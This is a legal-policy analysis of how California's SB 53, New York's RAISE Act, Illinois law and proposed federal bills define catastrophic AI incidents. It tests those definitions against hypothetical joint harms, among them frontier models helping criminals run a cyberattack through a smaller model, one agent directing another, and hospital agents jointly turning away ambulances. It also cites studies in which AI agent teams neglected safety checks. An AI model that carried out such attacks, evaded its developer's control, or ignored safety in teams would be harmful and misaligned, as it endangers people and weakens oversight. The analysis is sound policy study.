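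### The payment firms under SB 53

The companies behind A and B are frontier developers, and each deployed its model by letting customers use it. C's developer is not one, because it used only 4×10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. Even if that company had also trained a frontier model, its release of C would not count, because the relevant conduct must involve a frontier model.

The risk must be foreseeable and material. After the incidents of 2025 and 2026, a developer could hardly claim that nobody expected criminals to use its model to plan attacks or write software. It is harder to say whether a billion-dollar loss was a material risk before release, but we assume here that it was.

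B contributed materially on any reading a court is likely to adopt, because C broke in with the software that B wrote. Whether A also did depends on what it added to the plan. Its contribution was material if it worked out that the firms shared a supplier and that an attack should start there, but a court might call its help trivial if it only drew up a schedule of who would be awake when. This analysis assumes that A found the supplier.

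The loss exceeds the threshold by $200 million, though the developers could dispute some of it. If $300 million of it is income the firms would have earned while their systems were down, and lost income is not "property", the remaining $900 million is below the threshold. There were several victims, but C attacked them in one operation, so a court would probably find a single incident.

The remaining requirement is conduct, and AGORA's copy of SB 53 requires an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of three things. Expert-level assistance counts only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so help with a cyberattack doesn't qualify, however expert it is. No model evaded anyone's control, since C did exactly what the group wanted. C carried out a cyberattack without supervision, but it is not a frontier model. A and B are frontier models, but they worked with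 people who discussed the plan and asked for the software.

The harm therefore falls outside the definition, regardless of whether A and B "materially contribute" to it. The other kinds of critical safety incident don't apply either, because nobody was hurt and no model deceived its developer. The New York and Illinois statutes use the same words, so the result should be the same in those states from 1 January 2027.

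If C's developer had used 1.1×10^26 operations, a frontier model would have carried out the attack. The developers of A and B might then have had to report it, if a court accepted that one company's model can contribute to an attack by another's. They would have acted the same way in both cases, and they may not know how much computing power went into C.

This affects frameworks as well as incident reports. A large developer's framework has to address catastrophic risk. On this reading, that doesn't include the danger that the developer's model will help people prepare an attack for a smaller model to carry out, so the framework can leave it out.

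### The best argument for covering the attack

A state attorney general who wanted those reports could argue that A and B took part in the cyberattack themselves. SB 53 doesn't define "cyberattack", and an attack like this begins long before any money moves, because somebody has to find a weakness, write software and test it. If B tested its software against the firms' systems overnight while nobody watched, a frontier model carried out part of the attack without supervision.

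The attorney general could also rely on theft, one of the listed crimes. Under California criminal law, a person who knowingly plans a theft or supplies the tools for it is generally guilty of the theft. A person who had done what A and B did, knowing what the group wanted, could therefore be guilty of theft. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, such as alerting the public to serious risks from the most advanced models, which include A and B.

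Human supervision is the main obstacle to this argument. Members of the group discussed the plan with A and told B what to write, so people were involved in nearly everything the two models did. The point about theft is also weaker than it looks, because SB 53 lists four crimes and doesn't mention helping with them, whereas SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE Act both expressly included soliciting or aiding a crime.

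The bill's history suggests that the legislature meant to leave out models like C. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists "Excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the concessions to opponents. The legislature also found that models behind the frontier may one day need further legislation, a finding that would be odd if courts could already apply the act to them.

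The whistleblower rules support the same conclusion. Their version of the definition covers any foundation model, so the drafters evidently knew how to include smaller models and did so only in the rules that protect employees. The payment attack qualifies under that version. A safety employee at A's developer could therefore have a protected right to disclose a "catastrophic risk" that the company has no duty to assess. The employee would still have to reasonably believe that the risk endangers public health or safety, and a purely financial loss may not meet that condition.

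SB 53 helps the attorney general a little by encouraging, but not requiring, developers to report critical safety incidents that concern foundation models below the frontier model threshold. But all four kinds of critical safety incident require a frontier model, either directly or through the definition of catastrophic risk. Read literally, the encouragement applies to almost nothing, so the legislature may have meant the term more loosely.

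The literal reading is probably right for this example. The attorney general would have a real chance of winning only if A or B had done part of the break-in alone.

### The same attack under the two earlier texts

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act did not require the model that did the damage to be one of the models they regulated.

The final text of SB 1047, which AGORA also reproduces, covers damage from "a model" that attacked critical infrastructure, or from "an artificial intelligence model" that acted with limited oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. C's size doesn't matter in either case. The payment firms may count as critical infrastructure, because their collapse could badly damage the state's economic security. If they don't, C's unsupervised theft still qualifies. The loss is more than double the $500 million threshold.

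A covered model must also have caused or materially enabled the harm. This example assumes that A and B each cost over $100 million to train, making them covered models. B materially enabled the harm by writing C's software. A's developer has a better defence, because SB 1047's exclusion for combined software depended on whether the covered model contributed to the other software's *ability* to do harm. Knowing which supplier to attack arguably didn't add to C's abilities, but B's software clearly did. B's developer would probably have had to report within 72 hours, since SB 1047's reportable incidents included unauthorised use of a covered model to materially enable a critical harm.

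The 2025 text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) also refers to "an artificial intelligence model", which had to act without meaningful human intervention, as C did. The text covers damage to "rights in money or property", which leaves less room to argue about lost income. Both companies probably materially enabled the damage by releasing their models. But if a court decided that the criminals, not C, had inflicted the harm, the three conditions for intervening humans would have applied. B's developer might then have avoided attribution by showing that no reasonable safeguard would have stopped the criminals.

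| Question | SB 53 and the 2026 acts | SB 1047, final text | RAISE Act, 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model must carry out the attack? | A frontier model | Any AI model | Any AI model |
| Is the loss large enough? | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Did B contribute enough? | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Did A contribute enough? | Probably | Arguable | Probably |
| Does the harm count? | No | Yes, at least through B | Probably |

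The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the attack too, because it applied to foundation models of any size and to models that could "assist in" a cyberattack. California dropped this coverage between July and September 2025, and New York dropped it by adopting California's wording.

### When one model directs another

Suppose instead that the group doesn't use C and gives A the goal of stealing from the payment firms. A makes a plan and assigns the break-ins to B as a *sub-agent*, an agent that takes its instructions from another agent. A checks B's results before giving it the next job, and no person reviews the work until the money arrives.

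Model A supervises model B. SB 53 requires "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so the case depends on whether "human" applies to all three nouns. If it applied only to "oversight", B's developer could argue that A's checks were supervision and that the attack doesn't count. That reading would exclude any attack in which one model watched another, so a court would almost certainly apply "human" to all three. The harm counts, and both developers would have to report it.

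The harm should count if A directs C, although this is less obvious because C, the model that breaks in, is again too small. A chose the targets, started C and gave it its next instructions, all of which people did in the original example. A was therefore "engaging in conduct" that is a cyberattack, with C as its tool, just as a burglar who sends a trained monkey through a window has still committed a burglary.

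### Two halves of a weapon

In another variation, A and B each supply half of the help that a group needs to make and release a chemical weapon, which kills 120 people. The result under SB 53 depends on the phrase "expert-level assistance". The assistance must be in creating or releasing the weapon, but the definition doesn't require complete instructions. If A solves a difficult problem in making the chemical and B solves an equally difficult one in spreading it, each gives expert-level assistance by itself. Both contributions are also material, because the attack needed both.

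But suppose the group breaks one expert question into forty simple ones that a chemistry student could answer, and sends twenty to each model. The expertise lies in knowing what to ask and how the answers fit together, so it matters who divided up the question. If a frontier model divided it, that model gave the expert-level help and the incident qualifies. If a member of the group divided it, the incident qualifies only if a court reads "a frontier model" to include several models and considers their answers together. Even then, the developers could argue that the expertise came from a person and that their models only supplied reference information.

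The exclusion for public information makes attribution even harder. A company whose model pieced together the whole procedure probably couldn't rely on the exclusion, but if the procedure was split among several companies' models, each company will reply that its model gave only twenty answers that anybody could have looked up.

Neither of the earlier texts, SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE Act, required expert-level help. A regulated model only had to materially enable the creation or use of the weapon, so routine answers could count if the group needed them. SB 1047 had an exclusion for public information. The 2025 RAISE Act had none, although its conditions for intervening humans would have applied.

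### Two losses of $600 million

Suppose C is large enough to be a frontier model, so its unsupervised attack is on the list. It attacks half of the payment firms in March and the rest in June, and each attack costs $600 million. The total is still $1.2 billion, but SB 53 requires more than $1 billion from "a single incident".

A court would probably look at how the attacks were connected. If C broke into a supplier's network in March, stayed there and used the same access in June, that could be one incident with two thefts. If it started again in June with different software, there were probably two incidents, and neither is large enough. Using several models makes a single incident harder to prove, because if a group attacks with one company's model in March and another's in June, both companies have reason to argue that the attacks were separate.

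SB 1047 would have covered either attack alone, because $600 million is over its threshold. It also expressly mentioned a "series of cyberattacks". The 2025 RAISE Act had a $1 billion threshold but did not require the losses to come from a single incident, so the attorney general could have tried to add them together.

The single-incident rule matters more for reporting than for planning. A model that can steal $600 million twice can probably steal $1.2 billion in a single attack. A developer that learns about the March attack should therefore treat the larger loss as a foreseeable risk, even if it doesn't have to report the attack.

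### A modified copy or an imitation

C might also be a modified copy of A. Suppose A's developer trained A with 2×10^26 operations and published the weights. A third party then fine-tuned a copy to remove the safeguards, and the group used that copy, C, to run the attack.

SB 53 defines a frontier model by what it "was trained using", and copying a model doesn't change how it was trained, so C is a frontier model too. Publishing the weights was deployment and contributed materially to the attack, so the harm counts. A's developer may be slow to find out, since the copy runs on the criminals' machines.

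The result changes if the third party uses distillation to train an imitation of A, with 4×10^25 operations. SB 53 has no rule on distillation, so the new model is below the threshold and the attack falls outside the definition, even if the new model can do everything the modified copy could. Whether B's developer has a duty to report may therefore depend on whether the third party copied A's weights or trained a model to imitate A's answers, and possibly only the third party knows which.

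The 2025 RAISE Act would probably have treated the imitation as a frontier model. Under that act and SB 1047, the difference would have mattered less for this attack, because any AI model could have carried it out.

### Agents that do harm only together

In the last variation, which involves no criminals, thirty hospitals in one region each use an agent to manage admissions, and all the agents run on the same company's frontier model. During a heatwave, every emergency department fills up. Each agent follows its hospital's rules and sends ambulances on to the next hospital, where another agent does the same. Nobody is monitoring the agents that night, and 110 patients die because of the delays.

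If only one hospital had turned ambulances away, the others could have taken its patients. The developer's contribution is hard to deny, because its model made every decision. SB 53 refers to a "model", not to each running copy, so a court could treat the thirty agents' decisions as the conduct of one model. But as with the payment firms, the deaths don't count because the conduct isn't on the statute's list. No agent carried out a cyberattack or evaded anyone's control, and turning away an ambulance under hospital rules is not murder or assault.

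The company might still have to report the deaths as a loss of control, a category that doesn't depend on the list of conduct. But SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", and agents that followed their instructions were not obviously out of control.

SB 1047's catch-all for other grave harms could have covered the harm at the hospitals. The 2025 RAISE Act would have covered it only if a person acting the same way would have committed a crime requiring at least gross negligence. That seems doubtful when every agent was following its hospital's rules.

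| Changed facts | What decides the case in SB 53 | SB 53 | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A directs B | "human" | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |
| A directs C | "engaging in conduct" | Probably counts | Counts | Probably counts |
| A and B each give half the help for a weapon | "expert-level assistance" | Counts if either half is expert-level | Probably counts | Probably counts |
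| Two losses of $600 million | "a single incident" | Depends on how the attacks are connected | Counts | Arguable |
| C is a modified copy of A | "was trained using" | Counts | Counts | Probably counts |
| C is distilled from A | "was trained using" | Does not count | Counts | Probably counts |
| Thirty hospital agents | The list of conduct | Does not count | Probably counts | Doubtful |

### Evidence that groups can do worse than their members

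The hospital example is invented, but researchers have measured milder failures of the same kind. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

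The agents received 400 patient records and two conflicting goals. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to reach 95%. Treating 27 patients and discharging the other 73 costs an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

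Single agents gave more weight to safety than teams did. Teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't assume that a model whose teams do well on one task will be safe in teams on another.

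In the sepsis task, agents in teams often left problems to others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but the researchers did not control them, so this doesn't prove they caused it. The link was also weaker in the news task. Group chats and peer reviews did not reliably help. Teams did much better when one agent was in charge of safety and the manager had written down the safety requirements.

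Those agents shared a goal, but the hospital agents each serve a different employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and compete for something scarce. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings to compare teams, in which each person had an agent, with a single "coordinator" agent that served everyone.

The coordinator generally did better. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

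In the setting closest to the hospital example, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. To succeed, the agents had to book the urgent patient in time and find a new appointment for the patient who gave up their place. When the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls, teams of GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded in 56.9% of cases and the coordinator in 92.6%. For Opus 5, the figures were 70.2% and 84.6%. For 80% of the patients that Opus 5's teams failed to book in time, some agent knew every relevant fact by the end, so missing information was often not the problem.

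With clearer instructions about booking urgent patients, Opus 5's teams succeeded in 95.3% of cases across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator without those instructions. The teams also did better in the clinic when they could not message one another, although they could still read shared patient notes.

Neither study estimates how likely a disaster is. Nobody was at risk in these simulations, and Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. But the results give a developer good reason to doubt that tests of one agent will predict what thirty will do together. Deliberate misuse raises a similar concern, since Srinivasan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people misused combinations of individually safe models.

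### How far the contribution test reaches

Defenders of the three acts could argue that the contribution test is broad enough for most joint harms, and on causation they would be largely right. A model can contribute materially without being the only or main cause, and probably without being a necessary one. A developer does not escape the test in any of the variations simply because another company's model contributed more.

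The reply works best for weapons. When a group makes a nerve agent with help from three frontier models, an ordinary design program and a dozen people, the incident qualifies if at least one of those models gives expert-level help. Every developer whose model contributed materially may have to report it. The test works almost as well when a frontier model carries out an unsupervised cyberattack, however many other tools it uses.

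Even a broad test of contribution doesn't cover an incident that is not on the list, and it is sensible to limit the kinds of incident. Suppose a company's managers use a chatbot to draft false accounts, and banks that rely on them lose $1.1 billion in loans. The chatbot may have contributed materially, but few people would want its developer to report the fraud to the Office of Emergency Services. A legislature could reasonably treat the hospital deaths the same way, as a failure of widely used software that other laws already address.

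This defence is much weaker in the case of the payment firms. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list, and two frontier models helped to prepare this one. It is outside the definition only because the model that ran it was too small. Criminals have reason to run an attack with an open-weight model whether or not a developer files a report, because no company can watch or cut off such a model. If that model is below the threshold, as C is, the attack is outside the definition however much frontier models helped to prepare it.

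## Proposals to change who or what is assessed

The attack on the payment firms falls outside all three acts because the model that carried it out was too small. A legislature could close that gap by changing a few words, but some critics want a bigger change because they think a single model is the wrong thing to assess.

### Keeping the model as the unit

There is a good practical argument for the present approach. One company trains a frontier model, knows more about it than anyone else and can test it before release. If the company tests it badly or lies about the results, the state knows whom to sue. A combination of three models and a scanning tool has no equivalent developer, and it may exist only for the week in which a criminal group uses it.

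Large training runs are also fairly easy to track. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that they take scarce resources, mainly computing power and energy, so regulators can see which companies are scaling up and roughly predict what the next model will be able to do. Similarly, when California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, it must aim for ones that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify.

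This approach covers a joint harm whenever a frontier model does one of the listed things, however many other tools are involved. Its main weakness is that it can miss dangerous models trained with less computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics in 2024, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this kind also perform better when given more computing power to work through a question, which does not count as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less computing power to train.

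A legislature could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many models that pose little risk.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies at the frontier. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what these companies would have to do, which could range from publishing information to accepting constant oversight like that of nuclear power plants. For example, a company might have to disclose regularly whether it had found dangerous new tendencies in any model or system it trains, stores or deploys.

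Proponents of assessing the whole AI developer compare it to a bank. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so governments supervise the whole bank. An AI developer's products can also become riskier after release, for instance if attackers find a new way around the safeguards. By contrast, it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous as a result of something its manufacturer does after shipping it.

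Regulating companies would work best for joint harms when one company owns all the systems involved. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a sophisticated agent without dangerous unpublished data on biological threats, and a much weaker model with some of that data. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. Under the state acts, the weaker model may be too small to need an assessment, but a regulator of the whole company could require the company to assess the two together.

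This approach would help less with the attack on the payment firms, because that attack involves models from several companies. The developers of A and B would each have to examine their own models, but neither would learn what the group did with the other's. If C's developer spends only $200 million a year, it would have no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer for those models, but they would support massive investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

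They are less worried that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. Courts can already treat related companies as one, and so few firms are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

The states already regulate companies to some extent, since most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in revenue, and a developer's framework must cover its security and internal governance. However, those duties depend on the definition of a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this kind of mix of company-based and model-based regulation could be a sensible intermediate step.

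According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Such a body could require its members to compare their records after an attack. This would help investigations of joint harm more than regulating each company separately would.

### Judging the system where people use it

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing how and where people will use it. A phishing email might tell an employee to click on a link before a deadline. The email is malicious only because of the web page behind the link, which the model never saw, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all.

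The espionage campaign of 2025 supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the attackers gave Claude small technical tasks that looked legitimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks arrive, as with email scanners. They would also have outside testers find out what attackers can do with the latest models, so that others can prepare. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they proposed resilience as a central aim of AI policy.

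Their approach suits the thirty hospital agents. A test of the model alone would probably not show that the agents might all turn ambulances away on the same night, but a simulation of the region's hospitals in a heatwave might. Someone would have to be responsible for running that simulation, because if each hospital assessed only its own agent, they could all find nothing wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. This would cover a company that rents out access to model C, but not criminals who run a copy on their own machines.

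The main drawback is the burden on everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that defending against misuse in this way is expensive for society. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Read literally, the bill might have required one from a business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users can rarely detect dangerous tendencies that a model acquired in training.

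*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that ruling out either doesn't help. That seems right, especially for biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. The later trial of novices on biology tasks suggests that models help them more than a search engine does, although it did not test laboratory work.

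### Making each contributor liable

A legislature could also keep the definition and make everyone who contributes to a disaster pay for it. Under *strict liability*, a victim has to prove that the developer's model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. The legislature could make liability *joint and several* as well, so that any one contributor might have to pay for all of the harm.

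This kind of liability could cover every example in the previous section, including the hospital deaths, because it does not require a list of incidents or a minimum number of victims. It would also give developers a reason to prevent harms that no legislature has thought of. All three acts leave other legal remedies in place, so a state could add it without amending them.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who criticised the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444, has proposed strict liability for harms from advanced AI. Because a company can't pay for a disaster that bankrupts it, Weil would also allow punitive damages in cases of smaller harm where the company had risked a much larger one.

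Victims would still have to prove causation, however, and tracing a failure to the right agent remains unreliable. Joint and several liability could also be unfair. If the criminals have disappeared and C's developer has no money, A's developer might have to pay the whole $1.2 billion for help that made up a tenth of the attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers should morally bear some of the costs of misuse, but that nobody yet understands well how to divide the liability. They mention the principle of assigning it to whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. In the attack on the payment firms, that might be B's developer, if it could have recognised the requests for attack software, or equally the supplier whose weak security let the attackers in.

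### Smaller changes to the wording

Small amendments would close some of the gaps. The most useful one would probably let the listed conduct come from any AI model, as SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act did. The developer's own model would still have to be a frontier model, and the developer would still have to contribute materially. The attack on the payment firms would then count, as would the same attack by a model distilled from A.

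The drawback is that a developer would have to consider, before release, how its model might help smaller models it has never seen. This is less demanding than it sounds because the developer already has to consider how its model might help people it has never met.

A legislature could also allow linked incidents to be counted together by restoring the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", which California deleted in 2025. A long series of smaller attacks by one agent would then clearly count as one harm. But a developer might not realise for months that several small incidents were linked, and it would be hard to say when its reporting period began.

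Restoring the words "including other models" would achieve the least, because SB 53's exclusion for combined software probably covers other models already. Putting the words in the main definition would help slightly more, since they could confirm that a developer can contribute materially alongside other companies' models, though courts would probably reach that conclusion anyway.

Another change would require a developer to report when it only suspects that its model contributed. In New York and Illinois, a reasonable belief is already enough to start the reporting deadline, but a developer that knows about an attack and is unsure of its model's part in it could still decide to wait. Reports of suspected contribution would help the state match one company's records with another's, but many of these reports would be wrong.

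The European Union's AI Act shows how much broader a reporting rule can be. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

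One death is enough, and there is no list of things the AI must have done, so the hospital deaths would count from the first patient. Models A and B are also at least indirectly linked to the payment firms' losses, although the firms might have to show that losing money is harm to property.

For systems that the EU act classes as high-risk, the provider must report once it has established a causal link or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also track and report serious incidents. With such a broad definition, regulators may receive many reports about minor contributions, because almost any tool that criminals use, such as a van rental website, contributes indirectly to what they do.

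### What Congress is considering

Congress could make much of this debate irrelevant to the states. The main bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft's definition.

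| | The three state acts | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | The same | The same |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Help that is "not publicly available" with any of these or a cyber weapon | Creation or release of a biological weapon |
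| Cyberattacks | By a frontier model without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision | The same, but without the word "supervision" | A cyberattack |
| Evading control | By a frontier model, from its developer or user | The same | By the model, from its developer |

The FRONTIER Act keeps the phrases "materially contribute" and "a single incident". According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June did not include "a single incident", so the later bill is narrower than the draft when harm comes from several linked attacks.

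Adding cyber weapons to the list, however, could cover the attack on the payment firms. Model B, a frontier model, wrote the software that C used. If that software is a cyber weapon, which the bill does not define, then B itself did one of the listed things and C's size no longer matters.

B's developer could still argue that its help was "publicly available", because anyone could have got the same software from a rival's model. The bill's exclusion for public information does not treat information from other foundation models as public, but the clause on weapons has no such limit. The problem of the replaceable model, which SB 1047's drafters never quite solved, would therefore return in the weapons clause.

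The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order the suspension of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned versions, versions merged with another model, and later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. This addresses modification and distillation better than anything in the state acts. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act together with them, so an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights could probably keep using the model.

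Model C would still be too small to be a frontier model. A new Commerce Department official could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the definition to smaller models.

Anthropic's draft uses its definition more narrowly, to decide when the government may block a model, and requires the risk to be imminent as well as foreseeable. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. If the published summary of the list is complete, a nerve agent would not count, regardless of how many companies' models helped make it.

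Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and could never set standards for what counts as safe (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Any gap in the definition would therefore probably stay open until Congress acted again. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates criticised it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

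#### Whether the state definitions would survive

Both proposals would displace the main parts of the state acts. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. This counts against an argument California might make, that its obligations are not new because SB 53 is already in force.

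The state definitions might still matter in some places. Whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas, so California could perhaps keep its whistleblower rules, including their broader definition covering any foundation model. A state could probably also make contributors strictly liable, because liability for damages is not one of the three areas either.

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that one national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. This would help with joint harm, because one office would receive every developer's report and could compare them. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the state laws would lose their effect immediately, while the bill's system of private safety assessments would take years to set up. The bill's ban on state rules also has no end date, whereas the ban in the June draft would have lasted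 three years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws.

Anthropic's draft would displace the same three acts, according to Hashim, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

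### Who could change the state definitions

Unless Congress intervenes, the three legislatures can amend their acts at any time. The official reviews will come slowly, and California's will not cover the main problem, which lies in the definition of "catastrophic risk". The yearly review by the state's Department of Technology, first due by 1 January 2027, covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

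The department could still affect how the act applies to the attack on the payment firms. It must take international thresholds into account. If it recommended the EU's figure of 10^25 operations and the legislature agreed, model C would become a frontier model. That seems unlikely, because the definition is supposed to cover models at the frontier, and the computation used to train those models keeps increasing. The department must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the act's purposes, and the FRONTIER Act uses 10^26.

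New York's new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, has a wider remit. In yearly reports starting in January 2028, it may recommend changes to any part of the act. The legislature also authorised it to make rules and to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could use these powers to ask developers which other companies' models were involved in an incident and how sure they are of their own model's role.

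The office might even try to require reports of attacks that narrowly miss the definition, such as the one on the payment firms. A developer would probably challenge such a rule, arguing that an agency can't use reporting requirements to widen the legislature's definition.

Illinois's emergency management agency must produce its first report by January 2029, in consultation with the attorney general. The agency may recommend changes to any part of the act, including the definition of catastrophic risk.

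Federal wording could also take effect in the states without displacing their laws. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's rules, if the federal ones are substantially equivalent or stricter. New York's office has a similar power, but developers would have to send it copies of their federal reports. Illinois also requires the federal rules to include independent audits.
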